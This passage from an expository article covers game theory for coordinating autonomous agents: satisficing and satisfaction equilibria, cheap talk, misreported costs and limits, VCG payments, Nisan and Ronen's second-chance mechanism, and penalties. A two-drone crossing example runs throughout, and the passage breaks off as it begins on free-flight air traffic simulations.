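These theorems are about large groups with random preferences. With two actions per agent, Pradelski and Tarbush's error bound for the case of one second-best reply falls below 1% only when there are about 27 agents. Real coordination problems also have structure, and some games have no satisficing equilibrium unless at least one agent is content with its worst reply. Pradelski and Tarbush offer a different guarantee for structured games in which all the agents' preferences roughly follow one common ranking of the joint plans. Their example is a group of firms that prefer production processes whose inputs few others use.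 If the firms have identical preferences, a pure Nash equilibrium exists. If each firm would also like to share a process with one particular competitor when congestion is otherwise equal, there may be no pure Nash equilibrium, but there is still a plan in which every firm makes its best or second-best reply.

### When a collision ranks second

At the crossing, each drone has only two actions, so both are always in its top two. With k = 2, all four joint plans are satisficing equilibria, including the collision.

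| A flies | B flies | k = 1 (Nash) | k = 2 for both | Within both limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| direct | direct (collision) | no | yes | no |
| detour | direct | yes | yes | yes |
| direct | detour | yes | yes | yes |
| detour | detour | no | yes | yes |

Keeping one drone at k = 1 removes the collision, because a drone that makes its best reply never flies into another it could avoid. But this also removes the plan in which both detour, leaving only the two Nash equilibria.

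A designer could instead make sure k never exceeds the number of safe replies an agent has. If each drone could also hover until the other had passed, it would have two safe replies to "direct", and k = 2 would exclude the collision. But the designer would have to count the safe replies in every possible situation, and in crowded airspace there may be only one. Measuring losses also works if somebody assigns a large enough loss to a collision.

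Acceptance limits exclude the collision directly. *Satisfaction Equilibrium* (Ross and Chaib-draa, 2006) starts from the principle that an agent satisfied with its own payoff keeps its current action. *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues, 2011) develops this into a general definition for radio transmitters that share a frequency band and each need a minimum data rate. For every combination of the others' actions, an agent has a list of the actions that meet its limit. A joint plan is a satisfaction equilibrium if every agent's action is on its list for what the others are doing. At the crossing, the satisfaction equilibria are the three acceptable plans. Both drones detouring is now stable, because both meet their limits and neither will switch just to save minutes.

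Each list can also hold the agent's highest-ranked replies instead of the actions that meet a limit. If each list contains only the agent's best replies, satisfaction equilibrium becomes Nash equilibrium, as Perlaza and colleagues point out. If each list contains the agent's top k replies, satisfaction equilibrium becomes satisficing equilibrium.

Fixed limits may be incompatible, in which case no satisfaction equilibrium exists. Choosing among joint plans at random doesn't help, because everyone is certain to be satisfied only if every plan that might be chosen satisfies everyone. Perlaza and colleagues also define a weaker equilibrium, in which each agent is satisfied with at least a given probability. It exists whenever each agent is satisfied by at least one joint plan. But for two agents with two actions each, the guaranteed probability can be as low as one in four, which may be tolerable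 if failure means a dropped radio packet but not if it means a collision.

A designer who uses ranks can always get an equilibrium by raising k, but that equilibrium may be disastrous. Limits ensure that any equilibrium is acceptable, though one may not exist. They therefore seem better for agents that can do serious harm, as long as those agents have something safe to do when no plan exists. Perlaza and colleagues note that a radio can go into standby. A drone on the ground can do the same, but one in flight with a low battery may not be able to.

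### Knowing actions but not preferences

The result closest to declared intent is a short observation by Pradelski and Tarbush. If each agent knows which actions the others have chosen, and knows that its own action is one of its top k replies to them, then the joint plan is a satisficing equilibrium. No agent needs to know what the others want, what their k is or how they decide. This is almost true by definition, because each agent can check its own part of the plan using only the others' actions and its own ranking. The same reasoning works for acceptance limits.

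Other approaches require agents to know more. Pradelski and Tarbush contrast their observation with Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's work on Nash equilibria in which players randomise. For those equilibria, players also need to share beliefs about what everyone will do and know that the others are rational. Computing Stirling's compromises requires every agent's scores.

Pradelski and Tarbush connect their observation to the announcement test from economics. All the agents announce their actions at once, and the joint plan passes if nobody then wants to reconsider. If drone A announces "direct" and drone B announces "detour", neither has a reason to change. If both announce "direct" and k is 1, both have a reason to change. The test assumes that agents will do what they announce, though they may have reasons not to, and it doesn't specify how they arrive at announcements that pass.

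It also matters whether agents agree about what an action will achieve. Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge study this in *Intentions in Equilibrium* (2010) for agents that coordinate without a shared goal, unlike the teams in theories of joint intentions and SharedPlans. In one example, Bob decides to watch football at home, so Alice, who dislikes football, goes out to visit friends. Her intention depends on his even though they have no common plan.

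In Grant and colleagues' model, an intention pairs an action with the result the agent expects from it. An agent's benefit is the value it places on everything the agents' intentions achieve together, minus the cost of its own actions. Intentions are in equilibrium when no agent can raise its benefit by changing only its own intentions. Grant and colleagues prove that these equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a game built from the agents' beliefs, values and costs, so the agents maximise rather than satisfice.

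The equilibrium depends on whose beliefs define that game. In one example, Alice owns an office where Bob works. She would like a holiday, but only if Bob is well enough to keep the office open. Bob is ill and can take an antibiotic that works and costs 20, or a homeopathic remedy that costs 10 and doesn't work, though he believes it does. Alice values an open office at 150, a holiday at 50 and both together at 210, and the holiday costs her 30.

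| Beliefs used | Bob takes | Alice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| each agent's own | homeopathic remedy | stays |
| Bob's for both | homeopathic remedy | goes on holiday |
| Alice's for both | antibiotic | goes on holiday |
| the true facts | antibiotic | goes on holiday |

The example suggests that agents should declare what they will do, not only what they expect to achieve. If Bob tells Alice that he will take the homeopathic remedy, she knows that it won't work and stays, for a benefit of 150. If he tells her only that he will be well, which he honestly believes, and she believes him, she goes on holiday, the office closes and her benefit is 20.

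Confirming that the whole group is in equilibrium takes much more knowledge than playing one's own part. Grant and colleagues point out that an observer would need to know every agent's beliefs as well as its intentions. Checking even one agent's intentions is co-NP-complete when the agent has many recipes to combine, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely. The check becomes easy if each agent has only one intention or a small fixed number of recipes. Agents that only want to know whether everyone is content could instead have each one report yes or no.

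An equilibrium of intentions may not exist either. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, Alice wants to go to the pub unless Bob is there, and Bob wants to go only if Alice is there. Whatever they announce, one of them wants to reconsider, so they could keep revising their announcements forever. They would stop if either Alice or Bob would accept second best, as in the theorem in which only one agent has k = 2.

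### Reaching a stable plan

Agents may be unable to find a stable plan even when one exists. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) proves that finding a joint plan in which no agent makes its worst possible reply is as hard, in the worst case, as finding a pure Nash equilibrium. When each agent has two actions, the two problems are the same, since avoiding the worse action means choosing the better one. But the problem remains hard with more actions, even when all the agents want the same thing, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists. The paper also identifies a class of many-action games on networks in which avoiding the worst reply is easy but finding a pure Nash equilibrium is hard.

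A stable plan may be easier to reach in typical games than in the worst case. Pradelski and Tarbush analyse a procedure in which agents become active at random times. If nothing has changed since an agent was last active, it keeps its current action. Otherwise, it picks at random one of its top k replies to the current plan. They prove that if k is at least 2 for every agent and the number of actions per agent is bounded, the procedure ends in a satisficing equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of games as the number of agents grows. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

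The random timing matters because it can break cycles. Suppose both drones have k = 1, have declared "direct" and always revise at the same moment. Both switch to "detour", then both switch back, and this repeats forever. As soon as only one of them revises, they have a stable plan. With k = 2, however, both may happen to repeat "direct", and the procedure can settle on the collision.

Perlaza and colleagues use a simpler rule for agents with limits. Each agent keeps its action if it is satisfied and otherwise picks a new one at random. In their radio network, each transmitter needs only one bit from its own receiver, indicating whether the data rate was high enough. If a satisfaction equilibrium exists and every agent always has some satisfactory reply to the others, the rule finds an equilibrium in finite time.

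The rule can fail when an agent has what Perlaza and colleagues call a clipping action, which satisfies it whatever the others do. In their simulation, two transmitters each had 32 power levels. Once transmitter 2 chose full power, it stayed satisfied, and transmitter 1 could never reach its target. This happened in about 30% of runs. In 80% of the runs that reached an equilibrium, the transmitters needed fewer than 20 updates. Perlaza and colleagues suggest that a satisfied agent could change its action if it notices that others have been unsatisfied for a long time, but it would then need more than one bit of information.

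The rule also solves the case that a single declaration could not, where B's limit is only three minutes and B has no acceptable reply to A's "direct". Under the rule, B keeps changing its declaration and eventually declares "direct" too. The declared plan would now cause a collision, so A is also unsatisfied and starts changing its own declaration. The drones stop changing their declarations only when A declares "detour" and B declares "direct", the only plan within both limits. They must reach this plan before either drone reaches the crossing.

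Other theorists ask whether a rule of this kind could ever lead to a Nash equilibrium. In their work, an agent is satisfied only if it is making its best reply to the others. Satisfied agents must keep their strategies, while unsatisfied agents may switch to any strategy. Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues (2024) proved that in any finite game, if agents may randomise, some sequence of such moves leads from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium, though some of the moves may have to make agents worse off. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction Paths in Markov Games*, extended the result to games in which the situation changes as the agents act. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) shows that the result can fail when agents do not randomise. It gives a two-player game with only one pure Nash equilibrium, which no permitted sequence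 can reach from four of the starting points. Even where a path exists, the theorems do not give agents a way to recognise the right next step.

### Stable plans that waste time or money

A stable plan can be a poor one. At the crossing, the plan in which only B detours is stable by every definition in the table, although it loses four minutes when another plan would lose only one. Perlaza and colleagues refine their definition by giving each action a cost and requiring every agent to use the lowest-cost action that meets its limit. With delay as the cost, this rules out the plan in which both drones detour but still allows the one in which only B does.

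Looser definitions of equilibrium can let in better outcomes as well as worse ones. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each ask for between $2 and $11. If they ask for the same amount, they both get it. Otherwise both get the lower amount, with a $2 bonus for the player who asked for less and a $2 penalty for the other. The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both to ask for $2, but people in experiments tend to ask for large amounts. With k = 2, Pradelski and Tarbush find 14 equilibria among the 100 joint plans, including both players asking for $2 and both asking for $11. The looser definition includes the good outcome but doesn't help the players choose it, and Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that a theory of how agents select an equilibrium is still missing.

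### Lowering aspirations over time

Agents can sometimes find a good outcome without knowing anything about each other if they start by demanding too much and gradually ask for less. Jeffrey Stimpson and Michael Goodrich, one of Stirling's co-authors, developed such a rule. Their 2003 paper, *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, presents it as a form of bargaining that requires no knowledge of the game's payoffs or the other agents' actions.

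Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, tested the rule on a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent repeatedly divides units of a resource between a selfish goal and a group goal. In one version, three agents have two units each. If everyone gives everything to the group, each earns 1, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 0. An agent that gives everything while the others give nothing earns −1/3, and one that gives nothing while the others give everything earns 4/3. The only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give anything.

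Each agent has an aspiration, which is a moving acceptance limit. If its latest reward is at least as high as its aspiration, it repeats its action. Otherwise it picks an action at random. It then updates its aspiration, for example to 99% of the old aspiration plus 1% of the latest reward. Aspirations start so high that no joint plan can satisfy everybody, so the agents keep acting at random and their aspirations fall. Random play earns about 0.5 per round on average, so an aspiration that starts at 2 drops below 1 after about 110 rounds. Full cooperation is the only joint plan that gives the agents an average of 1, so it is the first that can satisfy them all. If they reach it by chance once their aspirations have fallen that far, they keep cooperating. An agent that exploits the others may be satisfied for a while, but the others are not, so they soon change their actions.

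In simulations, pairs of agents using the satisficing rule usually ended at or near full cooperation, while agents using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly learned to give nothing. The satisficing rule did much worse in larger groups. With ten agents and a moderate number of units, the average reward fell towards 0.5, the same as for random choices. The likely cause is that larger groups have so many possible joint plans. Ten agents with four possible contributions each will all choose full cooperation by chance about once in a million rounds, and by then their aspirations have fallen far enough for them to accept something worse.

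An agent that lowers its demands can still avoid being exploited. Stimpson and Goodrich prove that if the others never give anything, it will probably learn to give nothing too, provided that its aspiration falls slowly enough. For an agent with ten units that keeps 99% of its old aspiration each round, their formula guarantees about a 60% chance of this. Keeping 99.9% raises the guaranteed chance above 99.99%, but learning takes about ten times as long. In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, Crandall and Goodrich later argue that this learning rule is likely to end close to an outcome that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, they modify it to cooperate with copies of itself while remaining secure against exploiters.

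The rule suits agents that meet the same partners many times and can tolerate failure, such as robots that share a resource and lose only time when they get in each other's way. Drones could not use it in flight, because they would have to learn from collisions. They could run it on their declarations before take-off, but it would tend to favour the drone whose aspiration fell more slowly, since the other would become willing to detour first.

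## Theory: why agents misreport their intent and what can make them truthful

A drone that wants to fly direct can claim that it can't accept any detour, instead of lowering its demands more slowly than the other drone. An agent can misreport its plan, its costs or its acceptance limit, and some of these lies are easier to expose than others.

| Misreport | What drone A might do | What could expose it |
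| --- | --- | --- |
| false plan | declare "detour" and fly direct | A's flight path |
| false cost | say that its detour takes four minutes, when it takes one | a route map and a weather report |
| false acceptance limit | say that it accepts at most half a minute, when it accepts three | very little, unless A later accepts more |

Agents also misreport by mistake, for example when their software sends an outdated plan. Better incentives do little to prevent such mistakes, so engineers use agreement protocols, which let agents settle on one plan even if some messages are faulty.

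### When an announcement is believable

Declarations are usually cheap talk, which means that sending one carries no direct penalty and doesn't bind the sender. They can still be believable, because a listener who believes a lie makes a mistake that often hurts the liar too, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk*. In their example, a company has to give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only she knows her ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from what she says.

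Between these extremes, a speaker can be honest but vague. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the speaker divides the possible values of its private information into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true value is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected it, but the theorem stands.)

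Suppose that agent B reserves time for agent A on a shared test server. A's job is equally likely to take any time from zero to ten minutes, and only A knows how long it will take. B wants to reserve exactly the time needed, while A would like one extra minute. If B believed exact figures, A would add a minute, and if B subtracted a minute to correct for this, A would add two. But A can honestly report whether the job takes less or more than three minutes. B then reserves 1.5 or 6.5 minutes, the middle of each range. If A needs exactly three minutes, it would like four, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. If A needs two minutes, it would like three, which is closer to 1.5, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

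The more the agents' interests differ, the less they can credibly tell each other. A could distinguish up to seven ranges if it wanted only six extra seconds, but it could tell B nothing believable if it wanted two and a half extra minutes or more. Messages that give costs to the nearest second may therefore carry much less information than they appear to.

Who hears a message also affects how informative it can be. In *Who Says What*, Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study agents that each know part of the facts, send messages to their neighbours in a network, and then try to match their actions to both the facts and their neighbours' actions. If everyone hears everyone, reports can become almost fully informative as the agents' preferences converge. But if two agents can talk only to a third in the middle, reports may stay coarse even when all three have identical preferences, because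 neither outer agent knows what the other has told the middle one.

Ignoring all messages is also always an equilibrium, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Speakers whom nobody listens to may as well talk nonsense, which gives listeners good reason to keep ignoring them. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They expect listeners to start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Designers of software agents can fix the meaning of messages in advance, but the agents still have to judge whether to believe a message.

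### Announcing a plan

An announcement about the future also changes what the speaker will want to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. When two friends want to eat together, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests because a lie would leave the speaker eating alone.

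A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each earn 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner earns 5 and the other earns 8. Each wants the other to expect hard work but does better by being lazy, whatever the other expects.

In the simple case of the crossing, A gains nothing by lying about its plan, because "A detours" and "A flies direct" both pass both tests. If B believes "A detours", B flies direct, so A does best to detour, and saying it while flying direct would cause a collision. If B believes "A flies direct", B gets out of the way, so A can fly direct, and A would gain nothing by saying it if it had already decided to detour.

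The drones can still fail to coordinate if both announce "direct". Each message is believable on its own, but the two conflict. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way. In game-theoretic models, further rounds of talk make coordination more likely but never certain (Crawford 2017, *Modeling Strategic Communication*). Rabin showed that, given enough rounds, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. At the crossing, this limits A's expected loss to one minute and B's to four.

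*Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) studies players who want to coordinate but privately differ over which action to coordinate on. It finds that one simultaneous message from each player is enough for them to coordinate, and that the message can be just 0 or 1.

### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a self-committing message can still be worthless. Farrell and Rabin present his game as a hunt.

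| Artemis hunts | Calliope hunts | Artemis gets | Calliope gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stag | stag | 9 | 9 |
| stag | rabbits | 0 | 8 |
| rabbits | stag | 8 | 0 |
| rabbits | rabbits | 7 | 7 |

Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, so Artemis's message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing. But Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she hunts herself, because it raises Artemis's payoff from 0 to 9 if she hunts stag and from 7 to 8 if she hunts rabbits. She would therefore say "stag" in either case, and Aumann concludes that Calliope learns nothing from it. Calliope earns at least 7 by hunting rabbits but nothing by hunting stag alone, so she should hunt stag only if she is more than 87.5% sure that Artemis will too.

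Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. The answer seems to depend largely on whether Artemis decides what to hunt before or after she speaks. If she decides afterwards and expects Calliope to believe her, she prefers stag, because she would get 9 from stag and 8 from rabbits. If she has already settled on rabbits because she doesn't trust Calliope, she will say "stag" anyway. Game theorists still disagree about which case to analyse, and economists have studied the question in laboratory experiments.

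The crossing avoids Aumann's problem only as long as A knows what it will do. Suppose A expects to detour but might get an urgent order and need the direct route. A then wants B to stay away either way, so it declares "direct" to keep that route available. B loses four minutes, though A may still take the detour. Operators who reserve more airspace than they use have the same motive.

### Lying to a planner that stops early

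Agents can gain more by lying when they report costs and limits instead of plans. Suppose the drones send their delays and limits to a shared planner, a program that checks joint plans in a fixed order and picks the first one both drones accept. Both drones then carry out that plan.

Suppose the planner first checks the plan in which A detours. If both agents report honestly, the planner accepts it and A loses one minute. But A can claim that its detour takes four minutes. This exceeds A's limit of three, so the planner moves on to the plan in which B detours, which it accepts because B's four minutes are within its limit of five. A has saved one minute, and B has lost four. A could get the same result by reporting its detour correctly and claiming a limit of half a minute.

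Agents can also manipulate a planner that minimizes total delay by lying, but they need to know more to do it. If that planner ignores the agents' limits, A has to claim a detour of more than four minutes to push the delay onto B, so it needs an idea of how long B's delay would be. With a planner that tests acceptability, A's limit rules out any plan that exceeds it, so A needs to know only that B will accept what is left.

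If both drones use this trick, they may end up with no plan. Suppose A claims a limit of half a minute and B claims three minutes. The planner then rejects every joint plan, although both drones would actually accept three of the four.

### Charging agents for the delay they cause

Economists' general remedy for misreported costs is to charge each agent for the effect of its report on everyone else. The simplest case is William Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it would pay, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to other joint decisions, creating what economists call a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The mechanism is truthful, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting, whatever the others report.

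Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give a short proof, which works for costs as follows. Let c_i(o) be agent i's true cost under joint plan o, and r_j(o) the cost that agent j reports. The planner charges agent i the sum of the other agents' reported costs, minus an amount h_i that doesn't depend on i's report. Agent i's total burden is then

c_i(o) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(o) − h_i

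The first two terms add up to the group's total cost, using agent i's true cost and the others' reported costs. If i reports truthfully, a planner that minimises the total reported cost minimises this sum. Agent i can't change h_i, so it can't do better by lying.

A common choice for h_i is the cost the others would bear if agent i were absent. At the crossing this is zero, because either drone would fly direct if it were alone, so each drone pays for the other's delay. If both are honest, an optimal planner sends A on the detour, and A loses one minute and pays nothing. If A falsely calls its detour unacceptable, B detours and A owes for B's four minutes, so A does better by telling the truth.

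The charge has to go to someone other than B, such as the airspace operator. If B received it, B could raise its income by overstating its delay. The scheme also requires the agents to value minutes in a common currency.

### Why the charge fails when the planner stops early

VCG payments work only if the planner finds the best plan, and a good-enough planner may not. Suppose it first checks the plan in which B detours. Both drones can accept this plan, so the planner stops there. A flies direct but has to pay for B's four minutes. If A falsely calls the plan unacceptable, the planner goes on to the plan in which A detours, and A bears only one minute. (A's delay in the rejected plan is zero, so A would need some other excuse, such as a sensor fault that makes the direct route unsafe.)

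| Planner | A's report | Who detours | A's delay | A's charge | A's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first acceptable plan, no charge, checks "A detours" first | true | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | false | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| best plan, with charge | true | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | false | B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| first acceptable plan, with charge, checks "B detours" first | true | B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| | false | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

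In the last case, A's lie also helps the group, because it cuts the total delay from four minutes to one. Nisan and Ronen show that this is typical. With VCG payments, an agent's interest matches the group's, so its only reason to lie is to help the planner find a better plan.

The lie is harmless only if A guesses correctly. If B's detour took only half a minute one day, A's lie would raise the total delay from half a minute to a full minute. To know which lie helps, A has to know how much each plan would delay B and the order in which the planner checks plans. Good-enough planning was attractive partly because agents didn't need to know such things about each other.

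The result can also become unpredictable when several agents lie at once. Nisan and Ronen imagine an auction that mistakenly gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would like to bid just below Bob so that she wins instead, Bob would then like to bid below Alice, and so on. No bid is best regardless of what the others bid, and sometimes even Carol will win.

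### Which shortcuts keep agents honest

Nisan and Ronen give a condition under which a planner can settle for a good-enough plan and still keep agents honest. A planner's range is the set of plans it would pick for at least one combination of reports. With VCG payments, agents do best by reporting truthfully if the planner always picks the best plan in its range. The planner at the crossing doesn't meet this condition. It sends A on the detour for some reports and B for others, so both plans are in its range, but it picks the worse one.

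A designer can meet the condition by fixing a short list of plans in advance. With ten drones, a planner could draw up fifty joint plans before receiving any reports, then pick the one with the smallest total delay. No drone could gain by lying, because the planner chooses the best of those fifty plans.

For auctions of several items, Nisan and Ronen prove that this is almost the only way to keep VCG payments truthful. Suppose a truthful planner picks allocation y for some reports, but picks something worse than y when the agents have other values. Nisan and Ronen start from the reports that lead to y and give each agent in turn an overwhelmingly high value for its share of y. The planner must keep picking y at each step, since otherwise the agent could get y by returning to its old report. They then switch the agents, one at a time, to the values for which the planner was supposed to pick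 something worse. Again the planner must keep picking y at each step, or some agent would gain by lying. It therefore picks y for those values too, which contradicts the assumption.

Shortening the list can lead to very bad plans. If the list contains only "B detours", neither drone can gain by lying, since the reports make no difference. But B has to detour even if its detour takes four hours and A's takes one minute. Nisan and Ronen prove that, for a broad class of problems in which the planner tries to minimise total cost, a truthful planner that uses VCG payments either always chooses an optimal plan or sometimes chooses one that is arbitrarily far from optimal. The crossing belongs to this class if the planner ignores acceptance limits, leaves out the plan in which both drones detour, and allows for delays of any length. In auctions, any truthful planner that uses VCG payments and isn't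 optimal will sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it.

These theorems concern the worst case and apply only to VCG payments and a weighted version of them, although Nisan and Ronen knew of no other general method for making agents truthful. The theorems don't settle whether the auction result holds if an item's value has an upper limit or if the planner makes some choices at random. A good-enough planner for drones might do better than the theorems suggest, but its designer couldn't assume that adding VCG payments would make the drones honest.

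### Letting agents appeal

Nisan and Ronen's own remedy, the second-chance mechanism, lets an agent have the planner try a false report while the agent still reports its true costs. The planner's operator first publishes the planning program and a time limit. Each agent then submits its costs and an appeal, a small program that takes everyone's reports and suggests a different set to try. The planner runs once on the original reports and once on each appeal's suggestion. It compares the resulting plans using the costs the agents originally reported, picks the best, and charges VCG payments.

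At the crossing, A reports its true costs and submits the appeal "try again as if I had called B's detour unacceptable". The planner finds that the total delay would be four minutes under the original reports and one minute under the appeal, so it sends A on the detour. On a day when B's detour takes only half a minute, the planner keeps its first plan. The appeal therefore gives A any benefit the lie would have brought, without the risk of harm.

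If the agents are honest, the result is at least as good as the one the planner would have found by itself. If the planner and each appeal take at most time T, the computing time for n agents grows in proportion to nT.

Nisan and Ronen claim only that an honest agent won't know of any situation in which a lie would have served it better, which is weaker than strict truthfulness. They prove the claim for agents that look for weaknesses in the planner but not in the other agents' appeals. An agent that could predict those appeals might still find a useful lie, and Nisan and Ronen don't know whether agents would be able to predict them in practice.

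Simon's test has the advantage of not comparing one agent's costs with another's. The second-chance mechanism also loses this advantage, because it has to add up everyone's costs to compare plans. The agents therefore have to reveal their costs, even if their owners would rather keep them private.

### Keeping agents honest without money

Charging agents after every report is often impractical. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, propose keeping them uncertain instead. Their planner sets prices for activities in a network, such as subsidies for research, and asks agents about their preferences one at a time. Whether an agent gains by overstating or understating its preferences depends on parts of the network it can't see. The planner shows the agent several descriptions of those parts and tells it that only one is genuine. The planner designs the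 false ones so that a lie in either direction might leave the agent worse off.

This works for cautious agents, which stay close to the truth because they judge each report by its worst possible result. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, an optimistic agent overstates its preference, while an agent that averages over the descriptions understates it. Even the cautious agent lies if the planner allows a wide enough range of reports.

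Hiding the order in which the planner checks plans wouldn't have this effect at the crossing. As long as there are no charges and B accepts its detour, A never loses by calling its own detour unacceptable. A would have more reason not to lie if it didn't know B's limit, since the lie could then leave the drones without a plan.

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) uses data exchange in place of money. Agents, such as hospitals, first report their costs of collecting data and how much they would benefit from having more. A planner then recommends how much each should collect. The agents collect data at their own expense, and each pair swaps equal amounts, up to the size of the smaller collection. If the planner can enforce its recommendations, no agent gains by lying as long as the others are honest. The same is true if the planner can only exclude agents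 that deliver too little, provided it gives no credit for extra data.

Without enforcement, an agent can profit by misreporting and then disobeying. In Hakim and colleagues' example, each unit of data costs 1 to collect. Agent 1 gains 100 if it ends up with at least ten units, and agent 2 gains 20 if it ends up with at least eight.

| Agent 1's behaviour | Recommended to agents 1 and 2 | Collected by agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
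| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reports truthfully and obeys | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 94 | 16 |
| claims to need no data, then collects some | 0 and 8 | 5 and 8 | 95 | 12 |

If agent 1 is honest, it collects six units of data and receives four. If it falsely claims that data is worthless to it, the planner tells agent 2 to collect all eight units that agent 2 needs. Agent 1 then collects five units anyway and swaps them for five of agent 2's, so it still gets ten units but collects one fewer. The false report wouldn't help agent 1 if it obeyed the recommendation, because it would have no data and a payoff of 0. A planner that checks only whether false reports benefit agents that obey would therefore miss this strategy.

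### Penalties and deposits

In cheap talk, lying carries no penalty. Bhowmik and colleagues add one and analyse a speaker whose neighbour believes every report. The speaker is honest if the action it plans to take is close enough to the one it expects from its neighbour. How close the two actions must be depends on the size of the penalty, how much the speaker wants to coordinate, and how strongly the neighbour reacts to the report.

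A penalty also has to make up for the lies nobody catches. A's false limit saves it one minute, so if an inspector exposes one such lie in ten, the penalty has to be worth more than ten minutes. Honest agents will sometimes be penalized too, because wind or a software error can make a true report look false. If this happens at one crossing in fifty, a ten-minute penalty averages 12 seconds per crossing for an honest drone.

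A deposit makes a penalty easier to collect, since the system's operator already holds the money. But the operator can't take more than the deposit, so a small deposit won't deter a lie that saves a lot of time. Raising the deposit may keep small agent operators out. Penalties and deposits also don't deter an agent that wants to disrupt the system and doesn't care what it loses. For such agents, Zhang and colleagues suggest audits instead of payments.

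### Repeated meetings

Agents that meet often can punish each other without an inspector. Aumann's Nobel lecture (2018) explains that repeated-game theory can account for trust, loyalty and revenge even among entirely selfish players. According to the folk theorem, the theory's central result, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation that would fail if they met only once. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes repetition as perhaps the most effective approach to wasteful Nash equilibria.

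Suppose two drones meet every day and would both accept a four-minute detour. On half the days A's detour takes one minute and B's takes four, and on the other days the reverse is true. If both are honest, the drone with the shorter detour takes it, and each loses an average of half a minute a day. If they stop trusting each other and toss a coin, each loses an average of 1.25 minutes a day. A drone that lies about a one-minute detour therefore saves one minute that day but, if the other drone finds out, loses an extra 0.75 minutes a day from then on. If every lie is discovered, honesty is the better choice when the chance of meeting again is always at least 57%. If the other drone discovers only one lie in five, that chance has to be at least about 87%.

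Many agents don't meet that often, and an agent that can return under a new name can escape its reputation. Repetition also doesn't fully answer Aumann's objection. Farrell and Rabin describe two companies that could both earn more by cutting production. One proposes that both cut production for as long as neither cheats. The proposal is self-committing if both companies are patient, but it isn't self-signaling, because a company that plans to cheat also gains when its rival cuts production first. It becomes self-signaling only if the punishment for cheating leaves the cheater sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

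### Verification

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie about it. Disclosure would be verifiable if drone A could prove how long its detour takes. Withholding the proof might not help A much, because a drone with a long detour would benefit from showing it, so B could infer from A's silence that A's detour is short.

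Verification works best for plans, because other drones can compare A's flight with the plan it declared. But they can only do this once A is flying, which may be too late to avoid a collision. Costs are harder to check, because a route map shows how long a detour takes but not how much the delay costs the drone's owner.

Acceptance limits are the hardest to verify, because a limit describes what an owner would refuse, and the owner may never have to refuse it. A regulator could stop asking for limits and require every drone to accept any detour of up to five minutes. Drones could then no longer misreport their limits, but a drone carrying a transplant organ could not report that five minutes is too long.

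## Simulations: aircraft that avoid each other without a controller

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart by telling pilots where to fly, and each controller can keep track of only so many aircraft. In the 1990s, researchers began to study an alternative called free flight or airborne self-separation, in which pilots choose their own routes and onboard equipment helps them avoid other aircraft. Between 2005 and 2009, Stirling's group at Brigham Young University and a group in Italy simulated free flight using satisficing game theory. The later simulations described below use other methods.

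Under radar control, airliners must normally stay at least 5 nautical miles (9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (300 m) apart vertically. Two aircraft that are closer than both minimums have lost separation, though they may still be miles apart. In aviation, a conflict is a predicted loss of separation.

### One decision cycle

Hill, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *A cooperative multi-agent approach to free flight*, deal with the part of a flight between airports. They consider central control impractical there and want each aircraft to make its own decisions. In the version that Masci, Moniz and Tedeschi describe in *Services for Fault-Tolerant Conflict Resolution in Air Traffic Management* (2008), every aircraft repeats the same steps:

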